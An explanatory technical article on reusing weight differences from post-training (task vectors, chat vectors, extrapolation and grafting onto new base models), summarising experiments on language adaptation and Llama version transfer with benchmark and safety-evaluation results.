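# Transferring alignment through weight differences: chat vectors and model extrapolation

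## What is an alignment delta, and how can it be reused?

An alignment delta is a language model's weights after the training that turned it into an assistant, minus its weights before that training. It contains one number for each weight in the model. Researchers add the delta to other models to pass on the assistant's behaviour, or scale it up to strengthen that behaviour in the original model. They can also use the two versions of the model to score text, because comparing them shows which answers the training made more likely.

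Interest in reusing alignment deltas comes mostly from the amount of computing that post-training takes. A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and all the training after that is called post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the time and hardware involved. Training the 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, and post-training took up about nine of those days. During part of that time, the team ran the first stage at four learning rates in parallel, because nobody can yet work out from theory which settings suit a given base model. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors.

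Pretraining still costs far more than post-training, but the publisher of a base model pays for it once and others can build on the result, whereas post-training has to be repeated for each new base. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian et al., 2025) describes this as an ongoing problem for anyone who maintains a model for one language or profession, and *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu et al., 2025) puts the pace of new base releases at almost one a month. Post-training is even harder in languages other than English, because someone must first collect human judgements in the target language.

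The result of an earlier alignment run is often already public. Meta released Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 as both base models and finished assistants, so anyone can download a pair and subtract the base weights from the assistant's. This isn't possible for Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model, because its base model has not been released, as Ettinger and colleagues note.

### Weights, checkpoints and probabilities

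Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them, and θ stands for the whole list. A checkpoint is a copy of θ saved during training. If two checkpoints have the same architecture (the same layer count, layer widths and vocabulary), each weight in one corresponds to the weight at the same position in the other.

A running model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products get tiny very quickly, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

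log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens, and π is the model viewed as a distribution over answers. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, its probability is their product, 0.01, and its log-probability is −4.6.

Now take two checkpoints, π₀ from before post-training and π₁ from after. The log-probability shift of an answer is

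s(x, y) = log π₁(y | x) − log π₀(y | x).

The shift is about +0.69 if post-training doubled the chance of an answer and about −0.69 if it halved it. The subtraction removes what the base model already favoured, leaving only what training changed.

### What happens in post-training

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. It continues next-token training, but on example answers of the kind an assistant ought to give.

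Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern at OpenAI with 40 contractors. The contractors' demonstrations went into a supervised set of about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked outputs on some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. The language model then generated answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning trained it to produce answers that scored highly. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-weight model to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

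A reward model usually learns from comparisons alone. Under the standard Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

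Left to itself, reinforcement learning would drive the model into odd text that happens to score well. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. Training maximises the average, over answers the model itself generates, of

r(x, y) − β · s(x, y),

where s compares the model in training with the checkpoint it started from. The average of s over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the text it learned from, and without the penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

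Their own method, DPO, drops the separate reward model and the generation of answers during training. It takes pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer and minimises

−log σ(β · s(x, y⁺) − β · s(x, y⁻)).

Training raises the log-probability shift of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. This shift replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, which is why a pair of checkpoints can later act as a reward.

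Recent recipes apply these methods in sequence. Olmo 3 Think went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check (on a mathematics answer, for example) supplies much of the score. The term "alignment delta" is therefore loose, because the delta reflects all the training between the two checkpoints. For a 2025 reasoning model, that includes training to produce long chains of mathematical working as well as politeness and refusals.

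The choice of starting checkpoint matters for the same reason. In *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that supervised fine-tuning had moved the weights of zephyr-7b-dpo, an open 7B assistant, by 0.99 (the square root of the summed squared changes). The DPO preference training that followed moved them by only 0.036. In magnitude, a delta from the base model to the final assistant therefore comes almost entirely from supervised fine-tuning. Starting from the supervised checkpoint instead isolates the preference training.

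### Task vectors

The idea predates its use on chat models. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) defined a task vector, for any task, as a fine-tuned model's weights minus its starting weights, τ = θ₁ − θ₀. They edited a model with weights θ by the rule θ + λτ, choosing the coefficient λ on held-out data. With λ = 1 and θ = θ₀, the rule gives back the fine-tuned model, so it is useful only with a different coefficient or starting point.

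**Addition** applies several task vectors to one starting model: θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …). The team fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, separately on eight classification tasks, including satellite photographs and traffic signs. A model with two of the vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models. A model with all eight kept 91.2%.

**Negation** subtracts the scaled vector, giving θ₀ − λτ. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until a classifier flagged 57% of its output, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Flagged output fell from 4.8% to 0.8% in a sample of a thousand generations. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. The controls strengthen this result. A random vector of the same magnitude changed nothing, so the effect depends on the vector's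 direction. Training the model directly to get worse at toxic text brought the flagged share to zero, but perplexity exceeded ten billion and the model no longer produced language.

**Analogy** combines vectors from related tasks. If A is to B as C is to D, then

τ(D) ≈ τ(C) + (τ(B) − τ(A)).

To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data, the team built a vector by analogy. They took a vector for Amazon sentiment, added one for plain Yelp text and subtracted one for plain Amazon text. The text model T5-base reached 93.0% this way, compared with 92.3% when fine-tuned on Amazon sentiment alone and 93.4% with real Yelp labels. The gain over Amazon sentiment alone is small, and it shrank to a tenth of a point in the largest T5 they tried, so on these numbers analogy is the weakest of the operations.

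Every one of these experiments used models that descended from the same pretrained checkpoint, and the method requires identical architectures.

Later work has kept these operations but complicated the explanation of why they work. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested whether fine-tuning moves a network so little that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights, in which case adding vectors would add their effects. It replaced fine-tuned CLIP networks with linear approximations, and accuracy under addition dropped significantly, so something nonlinear contributes. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) studied the same operations theoretically in nonlinear transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), ranks addition as the most widely used operation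 but warns that it relies on different tasks occupying nearly perpendicular directions in weight space, and that combined vectors can produce behaviour that linear explanations don't predict.

Researchers still reuse weight differences. In August 2026, *Thinking at the Right Size* computed them on the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and applied them to other post-trained variants. The difference from the instruct version was competitive with a more resource-intensive version of the method on familiar tasks and slightly worse on unfamiliar ones.

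### Three uses of one pair of checkpoints

The alignment delta of an aligned model is Δ = θ₁ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the starting checkpoint and θ₁ is the post-trained one. The symbol θ′ denotes another model that has not had this training.

| Use | Formula | What must be available | Is training needed? | Must architectures match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graft Δ onto another model | θ′ + λΔ | Weights of θ₀, θ₁ and θ′ | No, only trial runs if λ needs tuning | Yes, and the tokenizer too |
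| Extrapolate along Δ | θ₁ + αΔ, with α > 0 | Weights of θ₀ and θ₁ | No, only trial runs to choose α | They do already: it is one model |
| Score answers by the log-probability shift | log π₁(y) − log π₀(y), for a given prompt | Only the probabilities from both checkpoints | Not to score; yes, to improve another model with the scores | No, though scoring token by token needs a common vocabulary |

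A single weight illustrates the difference between the first two rows. Suppose it is 0.500 in the starting checkpoint and 0.530 after post-training, so its entry in Δ is 0.030. In another base model, the same weight is 0.480. Grafting with λ = 1 sets it to 0.510. Extrapolating the aligned model with α = 0.5 sets it to 0.545, a value no training run produced. Each method applies the same operation to billions of weights at once.

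The delta used in grafting has several names. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) use the title's term for the difference between a base model and its chat version, which they added to a Llama 2 model that had been further pretrained on Chinese text. Lin and colleagues call the delta a diff vector, and Cao and colleagues call it ParamΔ, but the subtraction is the same. The Chinese model came from the same base as the delta, so the graft is task-vector addition in the 2022 sense, with one vector for the language and one for the chat behaviour. The 2022 results do not establish that grafting works on a newly pretrained base that does not share that ancestor.

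Extrapolation also applies a single task vector, with a coefficient above one, because θ₁ + αΔ equals θ₀ + (1 + α)Δ. Negation moves along the same line in the opposite direction. Zheng and colleagues call their version of extrapolation ExPO and start from the supervised checkpoint. They choose α by generating answers and grading them with a reward model, which took about half a GPU-hour for a 7B model.

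An alignment delta can also be used to score text, without being added to another model's weights. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) run reinforcement learning on a small model, then train a larger one to produce text that scores highly under the small model's shift. They do this because reinforcement learning takes more computing time on larger models, which must generate all their own practice answers and do so more slowly. The method relies on an identity also used in DPO. If the small model reached the exact optimum of KL-penalised training, its shift equals the reward it was trained on, up to a scale factor and a constant per prompt. The larger model still has to train and generate text, with its own KL penalty (β′, to distinguish it from the small model's β), but nobody needs to check its answers. *Waypoint-OPD* (October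 2026) develops the same token-by-token signal further.

It is much less clear what a delta carries than how to compute it. It might carry a conversational style, a habit of refusing dangerous requests, real skill at mathematics, or a mixture that only partly transfers to another model. It is also unclear how the uses of a delta relate to one another. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so doubling Δ does not generally double the log-probability shift, and the resulting model may differ from the one that twice the reward would have produced. The uses also fail in different ways. Grafts work best between models whose weights are close together, extrapolating too far produces gibberish, and a model trained on the shift can keep raising its score after its accuracy has stopped improving.

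## Can a chat vector make a model adapted to another language follow instructions?

To build an assistant in a new language, teams usually continue pretraining an English-centred base model on text in that language. The resulting model writes fluently but is still a base model, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Huang and colleagues tested whether adding a chat vector could replace the supervised fine-tuning and RLHF that would normally follow.

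### The Traditional Chinese experiment

They took the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 base model and continued its next-token training on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, including news, Wikipedia and government reports. They then added the chat vector from Llama 2-Chat, Meta's assistant version, at full strength:

θ_new = θ_CP + (θ_chat − θ_base),

where θ_CP stands for the weights after continued pretraining. The method needs no conversations in Chinese.

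For comparison, they built three other models. For the first, they followed common practice and fine-tuned the Chinese model on about 80,000 prompts and answers written by GPT-4 in Traditional Chinese. For the second, they added the chat vector after the same fine-tuning. For the third, they started from Llama 2-Chat instead of the base model and did both the Chinese pretraining and the fine-tuning. This third model tests whether starting from a chat model makes the weight arithmetic unnecessary.

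GPT-4 graded the models' answers to the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 open-ended prompts in eight categories, after translating the prompts into Chinese. It wrote its own answer to each prompt as a reference worth ten points, then rated every other model's answer against it for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, detail and use of the target language. A model's score is its average over the prompts. To test safety, the team drew 200 prompts from each of seven categories of a Chinese test set and had GPT-3.5 label the answers safe or unsafe. They also tried 1,000 role-play prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving.

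| Version of the 13B model | Vicuna score | Vicuna score with a system prompt | Unsafe answers, insults | Unsafe answers, crime | Unsafe answers, role-play attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.13 | 5.50 | 66.0% | 37.5% | 46.6% |
| Chinese pretraining, chat vector | 7.03 | 6.04 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 23.0% |
| Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning, chat vector | 7.37 | 7.06 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 32.1% |
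| Llama 2-Chat, Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.46 | 5.89 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 31.3% |

The chat vector alone beat fine-tuning alone. GPT-4 wrote both the reference answers and the fine-tuning data, so any preference it has for its own style should have helped the fine-tuned model, which makes the result a little more believable. Combining the two methods added only a further 0.34 points on 80 questions, or about one point with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation).

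The safety gap is much wider. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers taught the model to be helpful, but apparently not when to refuse. When asked how to obtain each new password from a bank's system, the fine-tuned model suggested ways to attack the bank, while both models with the chat vector declined. In a separate test of how models continue unpleasant text, the vector cut the share of toxic continuations to an eighth of the pretrained model's share, while fine-tuning cut it to half. Adding fine-tuning to the vector did not always help, since the model with both gave unsafe answers to the role-play attacks more often than the model with the vector alone.

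Training that started from Llama 2-Chat produced a weaker assistant than adding the vector at the end. Huang and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. In their example, a user asks the model to remember the phrase "lightning bolt". The model that started as Llama 2-Chat forgot the phrase, while the fine-tuned model with the vector recalled it, even though the fine-tuning data contained no conversations longer than one exchange. This is a single hand-picked example, but it is consistent with the scores.

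### Other languages, other donors and retained knowledge

The method also worked with other models. A Korean version of Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 with fine-tuning instead. The Traditional Chinese model scored 7.28 and 6.85 with chat vectors from two other Llama 2 assistants, Xwin and Tulu 2, close to its 7.03 with the vector from Meta's own chat model. Breeze, a version of Mistral 7B with further pretraining in Traditional Chinese, scored 7.77 with Mistral's chat vector, higher than the official Breeze-Instruct at 7.34.

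Huang and colleagues used smaller 7B models with different training data to test whether adding the chat vector damages what a model already knows. On TMMLU+, a Chinese exam covering 66 subjects, accuracy was 25.91% after continued pretraining and 26.93% with the chat vector. They take this as a sign that knowledge survived, but the test can't really show that. The questions have four options, so guessing already scores about 25%, and accuracy could hardly have fallen even if the chat vector had damaged the model's knowledge.

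The English test is more informative. The model fine-tuned in Chinese scored 1.64 on the English Vicuna questions, compared with 7.04 for the chat-vector model and 7.91 for Llama 2-Chat. The chat-vector model also scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned one in Chinese, at 6.58 to 6.33. Reversing the order, with the vector added first and fine-tuning done afterwards, gave 6.49, so in this series fine-tuning did not improve a model that already had the vector.

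### When the vocabulary has changed

Breeze needed special treatment because its vocabulary differs in size from Mistral's. A language model's embedding layer is a table of input weights with one row for each token. A second table at the output turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Teams adapting a model to another script often add tokens, because a tokenizer built mainly on English splits other scripts into many small pieces. Both tables then have more rows than the donor's, and the new rows have no counterpart in the delta. If the new tokenizer also numbers its tokens differently, the same row may stand for unrelated tokens in the two models, so adding the donor's change to it makes no sense.

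Huang and colleagues added the delta, scaled by λ = 0.5, to every layer except the two tables. They don't compare this with other settings, so we can't tell from the good Breeze score how much either choice mattered.

### Answers in the wrong language

Llama 2-Chat tends to answer Chinese prompts in English, and its delta can transfer this behavior too. In the main experiment, 7.5% of the chat-vector model's Vicuna answers and 37.4% of its answers to safety prompts were not in Chinese. This language leakage was far worse on Chinese-LLaMA 13B, another team's Chinese adaptation of Llama 2. Huang and colleagues tested both that model and its fine-tuned version, Chinese-Alpaca, with the full vector and with half of it.

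| Version of Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Vicuna score | Vicuna answers in Chinese | Safety answers in Chinese | Unsafe answers, insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat vector (λ = 1) | 7.07 | 65.0% | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Half chat vector (λ = 0.5) | 4.61 | 100% | 99.9% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 7.58 | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning, full chat vector | 7.86 | 66.3% | 48.1% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning, half chat vector | 7.89 | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |

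With the chat vector added at full strength, the model looks safe, with 2.5% unsafe answers to insult prompts. But about four in five of its answers across the safety prompts were in the wrong language, and a refusal in English still counts as safe. The Vicuna grade is suspect for a similar reason. GPT-4 gave the model 7.07 even though a third of its answers weren't in Chinese and GPT-4 had instructions to take the language into account.

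Halving the vector made the model answer in Chinese but removed much of the vector's benefit. The Vicuna score dropped to 4.61, and nearly half the answers to insult prompts were unsafe. Only the fine-tuned model avoided this loss at half strength, presumably because it had already learned to answer questions in Chinese and depended less on the vector. At full strength, fine-tuning raised the share of safety answers in Chinese from 20.9% to 48.1% but barely changed the share on Vicuna. On this model, fine-tuning alone worked better than the vector alone, the reverse of the main experiment, so the ranking depends on how good the fine-tuning is.

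Choosing λ therefore requires measuring at least the share of answers in the right language and the quality of those answers, because one can rise while the other falls. The team reported results for Chinese-LLaMA only at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and left a method for finding the best value to later research. A value in between might have suited the model without fine-tuning better than either.

They also acknowledge two larger gaps. Nearly all the evidence comes from automatic graders, with no human evaluation. They also could not obtain the data behind Llama 2-Chat's RLHF, so they had no baseline model that went through the same RLHF after Chinese pretraining. The experiments show the vector beating one kind of fine-tuning, which is an easier test than beating that baseline.

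### ElChat: adapting the assistant directly

Nobody outside the companies can compute a chat vector for Microsoft's Phi-4 or LG's EXAONE 3.5, because only the chat models are public. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) trained the chat model itself further, the approach that did badly in the Chinese experiment, and then tried to repair the damage. Their method, ElChat, has three steps and uses plain text in the target language, with no conversations.

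1. Add 10,000 target-language tokens to the chat model's vocabulary and train on 500 million tokens of text. Each new token starts with the average weights of the pieces the old tokenizer would have split it into. Training touches only the embedding and output tables and the two layers at each end of the network.
2. Merge the result with the original chat model, layer by layer, leaving out the two vocabulary tables. For Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the outermost layers take 70% from the adapted model, and the next ones in take half from each.
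3. Copy back the original weights of the special tokens that mark where a user's or an assistant's turn begins and ends. Plain text contains no such markers, and training on it can spoil them.

The merging in step 2 follows an arc between the two sets of weights (a method called SLERP), but plain averaging gave similar results. With averaging, the operation looks familiar:

θ_merged = θ_chat + w(θ_adapted − θ_chat),

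with w at 0.7 or 0.5 depending on the layer. This scales down what the model learned about the new language, whereas a chat vector with λ below one scales down what it learned about being an assistant.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the two methods on Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. They added the chat vector to a base model with the same vocabulary expansion and training text. The table gives averages over the seven languages. Two of the tests are in English: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The other two tests are in the target languages, and the translation score measures overlap with a reference translation.

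| Test | Qwen2.5 7B chat, unadapted | Chat vector | ElChat | Llama 3.1 8B chat, unadapted | Chat vector | ElChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (%) | 70 | 39 | 54 | 73 | 38 | 47 |
| GSM8K (%) | 70 | 50 | 70 | 84 | 33 | 58 |
| Reading comprehension (%) | 50 | 75 | 69 | 54 | 47 | 59 |
| Translation from English | 19 | 34 | 39 | 28 | 39 | 36 |

Adding the chat vector raised the share of IFEval instructions that the adapted Llama base model satisfied from about 13% to 38%. That is roughly half the donor's score, and ElChat kept more of the assistant's ability on both English tests. Neither method did well on open-ended English requests with Llama 3.1. The original chat model won 34% of comparisons with GPT-4, while both adapted versions won under 3%.

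In the target languages, the chat vector and ElChat performed more evenly. The chat vector did better at reading comprehension on Qwen2.5 and translation on Llama, and ElChat did better on the other two combinations of task and model. The chat vector's worst result was in reading comprehension on Llama, where adding it lowered the adapted base model's score from 61% to 47%, below that of the unadapted chat model. On mathematics problems in Bengali, ElChat led by 20 points on Llama and trailed by 14 on Qwen2.5. The chat vector usually did better on two tests of hateful language, by up to six points, while ElChat did better on truthfulness. Both kept the main practical benefit of the larger vocabulary, generating text two to six times as fast as the unadapted model.

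When ElChat's steps were removed one at a time on Llama, IFEval fell from 47% to 39% without the copied special tokens and to 34% without the merge. Removing only the copying also lowered GSM8K by 21 points. A few rows in the vocabulary tables can evidently matter a great deal, which suggests that leaving those tables out when adding a chat vector, as with Breeze, may hurt models that rely on dedicated turn markers.

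The comparison isn't perfectly even, because ElChat's mixing ratios vary by layer and by model, while Yamaguchi and colleagues mention no tuning of λ for the chat vector. They also trained only a few layers on a modest amount of text, unlike the 2023 experiment, so their test doesn't replicate it.

In a smaller test on Qwen3 14B in Amharic, Bengali and Telugu, the chat vector had little effect. IFEval averaged 27% before the addition and 30% after, compared with 60% for ElChat and 65% for the original chat model. Training the chat model on the same text without new tokens, merging or copying reached 61%, so most of ElChat's advantage on this model seems to come from starting with the chat model. Adaptation of this kind can also reduce performance in a language that a model already handles well. Qwen3 officially supports Bengali and Telugu, and on a general-knowledge test in Bengali, both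 adapted versions scored about 40%, while the original chat model scored 58%. Both methods still improved results in Amharic, which Qwen3 doesn't officially support.

### Adding the language instead of the assistant

Both approaches have a close relative in which the language moves and the assistant stays put. *Merge and Conquer* tests it by merging target-language weights into an existing instruction-following model. At full strength this is the same as adding a chat vector, because

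θ_CP + (θ_chat − θ_base) = θ_chat + (θ_CP − θ_base).

The two approaches differ only in which delta is scaled. Scaling the chat delta can weaken the assistant's behavior but leaves the language training intact, and scaling the language delta does the reverse. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) reports substantial gains for Basque, with simple linear merging and task arithmetic doing best overall among the methods it compared. Instruction following was still partly sensitive to the merge, so keeping the chat delta at full strength doesn't fully protect it.

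### Chat vectors in 2026

Teams building models for smaller languages still use chat vectors, usually as one stage among several. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model, to Estonian. They continued pretraining on 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, plus English, code and mathematics. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on 766,000 examples, followed by DPO on preference data, which they did not tune much. Finally, they added each model's own chat vector.

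On an Estonian translation of IFEval, adding the chat vector raised the Llama version's score from 51.7% to 61.4% and the Apertus version's from 46.7% to 56.1%. The unadapted Llama and Apertus assistants scored 38.0% and 54.8%. For Llama, the combined model clearly beat both the adapted model and the unadapted assistant, as it had in Chinese. For Apertus, the vector mostly restored ability that the team's own post-training had failed to reproduce. English instruction following and reasoning also recovered substantially.

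The Llama version also gained 12 points on Estonian national exam questions and 14 on Estonian grammar, while its trivia score barely changed (42.5% to 42.9%). The vector probably didn't teach the model Estonian grammar, since it came from an English-centred assistant. These tests require the model to write out its choice, so part of the gain may come from answering in the expected form. The flat trivia score is consistent with this explanation, because trivia depends on knowledge the vector doesn't contain.

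In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added the full vector to two Qwen3 models earlier in the process, straight after continued pretraining on 784 million tokens of Cantonese and Hong Kong-related text. The 8B model scored 69.51 on a Hong Kong benchmark, about 3% higher than its donor, the official Qwen3 8B assistant that supplied the vector. The larger 30B-A3B model, a mixture of experts that sends each token through only part of its network, scored 74.36, which was 1.94 points below its donor. Most of that loss came from an English exam, where the model had trouble ending about 4% of its answers. The larger model's donor was also a specialised reasoning release, so the experiment doesn't show whether the architecture or the donor caused the drop.

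These models write out their reasoning before answering, so leakage also appears in the reasoning, where multiple-choice scores don't detect it. On a sample mathematics problem in Cantonese, all four models (the two donors and the two merged models) got the right answer, but both 8B models reasoned in Simplified Chinese. That script uses one character for two Cantonese words, "only" and the counting word for eggs. The larger donor reasoned in Cantonese, while its merged counterpart drifted into formal vocabulary shared with Mandarin. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the language of the reasoning mostly follows the donor, with only a slight influence from the Cantonese pretraining.

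Correcting it took far more computing than the addition, which required no training. Supervised fine-tuning on scarce, machine-translated reasoning examples shortened the larger model's reasoning to about a tenth of its former length and lowered its scores. DPO recovered part of the loss. The team then spent 1,256 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for the larger model, with a reward that depended on reasoning in Cantonese and in Traditional characters. The resulting model reasons in Cantonese and scores 73.16, which is 1.20 points below the merged model it came from.

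## Can post-training be carried over to the next version of a base model?

A team that adapts a model to a new language controls the change to the base. When the original developer releases a new base, the change may be larger, and outsiders often know little about it. Grafting could spare anyone who fine-tuned the old version from repeating the work. If θ₀ is the old base, θ₁ is its post-trained version and θ′₀ is the new base, the new assistant is approximately

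θ′₁ ≈ θ′₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀).

Adding the old version's post-training delta to the new base would exactly reproduce the new post-trained model if post-training changed each weight by the same amount in both versions. Lin and colleagues call this transfer recycling, and they call adding a newer version's delta to an older base backporting. Backporting suits people whose older base works better for their language or task but who want the newer assistant training.

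### Small updates to the same base

The mildest update to a base model is extra pretraining on recent text. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) trained the Llama 3 8B base model on up to a billion tokens of news published after December 2023, then added the delta of Llama 3 8B Instruct. For comparison, they trained the Instruct model itself on the same news.

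After a billion tokens of direct training, the assistant followed only 41% of IFEval instructions, down from 53% (on the test's lenient count). The grafted model followed 58%, and its average over all the benchmarks was about the same as the original assistant's (63.1 versus 62.9). The exception was GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where the grafted model got 73% of problems right under lenient answer matching but only 50% under strict matching, while the original assistant scored 75% on both. The grafted model could apparently still solve the problems but often didn't write the answer in the expected form. The news training had already lowered the base model's strict score by ten points, so the delta is probably not the only cause.

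Cao and colleagues tried a much smaller update, training Llama 3.1 on a single invented document, the biography of a neuroscientist called Dr. Fantasy, and then adding the model's usual delta. The grafted 8B model answered 77% of 60 questions about him correctly, while the official assistant answered none. Most of its other scores barely moved, but it lost 9 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 11 on BFCL, a test of calling software tools, which are large drops for 125 short training steps. Cao and colleagues suggest that the drops may come from a small loss in the transfer, variation in the evaluation setup, or their not lowering the learning rate gradually at the end of training. The 70B model lost less, about one point on HumanEval and four on BFCL.

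### From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1

Most of the evidence from real new releases comes from one pair of models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lin and colleagues added the Llama 3 delta to the Llama 3.1 base and raised its IFEval score from 36.4% to 83.3%, a gain of 46.9 percentage points (which they write as 46.9%). Meta's own post-trained version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored lower on this test, at 80.5%.

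The gain looks large partly because it is measured against a base model with no instruction training. The old Llama 3 assistant already scored 76.6%, and the grafted model scores 6.7 points higher than that.

Lin and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, so there are scores for every combination of base and delta. The average in this table covers ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. MATH contains competition problems, and MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects.

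| Base (8B) | Delta added | Average | IFEval | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 36.5 | 34.5 | 17.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 36.8 | 36.4 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 (official assistant) | 49.8 | 76.6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 (recycled) | 51.2 | 83.3 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 (backported) | 53.0 | 76.6 | 44.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 (official assistant) | 55.2 | 80.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |

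Upgrading the base adds 1.4 or 2.2 points to the average, depending on the delta, while upgrading the delta adds 3.2 or 4.0, depending on the base. The old base with the new delta also beats the new base with the old delta. Most of the improvement between Meta's two assistants therefore seems to come from better post-training, which is missing when the old delta is reused.

This also limits the sense in which the recycled model is "comparable to full post-training." It beats the official Llama 3.1 assistant on four of the ten benchmarks, one of them by a tenth of a point. It trails by 20 points on MATH, 7 on GSM8K and 8 on MMLU, where it also scores slightly below its own base model.

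The two base models have almost the same average score, and neither Lin's team nor Cao's reports how far apart the models' weights are. Tests on this pair can show that a delta still works on a new release, but they can't show much about whether the assistant inherits a large improvement in the base model.

Some of the gain comes from a shift to step-by-step answers, which Lin and colleagues saw consistently. One sample problem asks how old Vince is if Liam is 16 and was twice Vince's age two years ago. The Llama 3.1 base model correctly worked out that Vince was 7 then, but gave that as his current age. The grafted model wrote numbered steps, added the two years and answered 9.

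Cao and colleagues, at Meta, built the same 8B graft and got similar results. Their IFEval scores for the graft and both official assistants are lower than Lin's, but the graft again scores slightly higher than the official Llama 3.1 assistant, 72.3 to 71.5. It again scores far lower on MATH, 28.9 to 49.7. They also tested tool use on API-Bank, where the graft scored 51.9 and the official Llama 3.1 assistant scored 82.1. The old Llama 3 assistant scored 48.9, so the weakness probably came from the delta.

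### The 95% and 98% figures

Cao and colleagues report that the grafted 70B model reaches about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 assistant's performance, averaging 75.9 against 80.1 on twelve benchmarks. But the old Llama 3 70B assistant averages 76.2 on the same tests, so it also reaches 95% without grafting. At 8B, the grafted model averages 59.9, slightly above the old assistant's 58.9 and below the official new assistant's 66.3. Grafting preserves the old assistant's abilities on the new base but adds little to them. Cao and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may reflect Llama 3.1's more thorough post-training, which fits the comparison of bases and deltas above.

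A higher figure has also circulated. Cao, Wu and colleagues, in *ParamΔ for Direct Mixing*, the abstract on the ICLR conference site, claim "98% of transfer efficiency" and a performance gap below 2%. The full paper shows where this comes from. For each test, the team predicted the graft's score by simple addition:

predicted score = new base's score + (old assistant's score − old base's score).

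They then plotted actual scores against predicted ones, with more than 500 points in each plot, and fitted a straight line. Its slope is 0.98, and the prediction accounts for over 99% of the variation.

This measures how well the gains add up, not how close the graft comes to full post-training. On MATH at 8B, the formula predicts 11.3 + 27.6 − 10.4 = 28.5. The graft scored 28.9, which is close to the prediction but only 58% of the official assistant's score. Single predictions can also be far off. On API-Bank at 70B, the formula predicts 60.6, but the graft scored 82.9. The full paper's abstract gives the 95% figure instead, which is more useful for deciding whether to skip post-training.

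Both teams tested knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction following, and Cao's team also tested tool use, but neither ran a safety benchmark. Lin and colleagues warn, though, that reusing a delta could pass on biases or other unwanted behaviour from the source model.

### Specialised deltas

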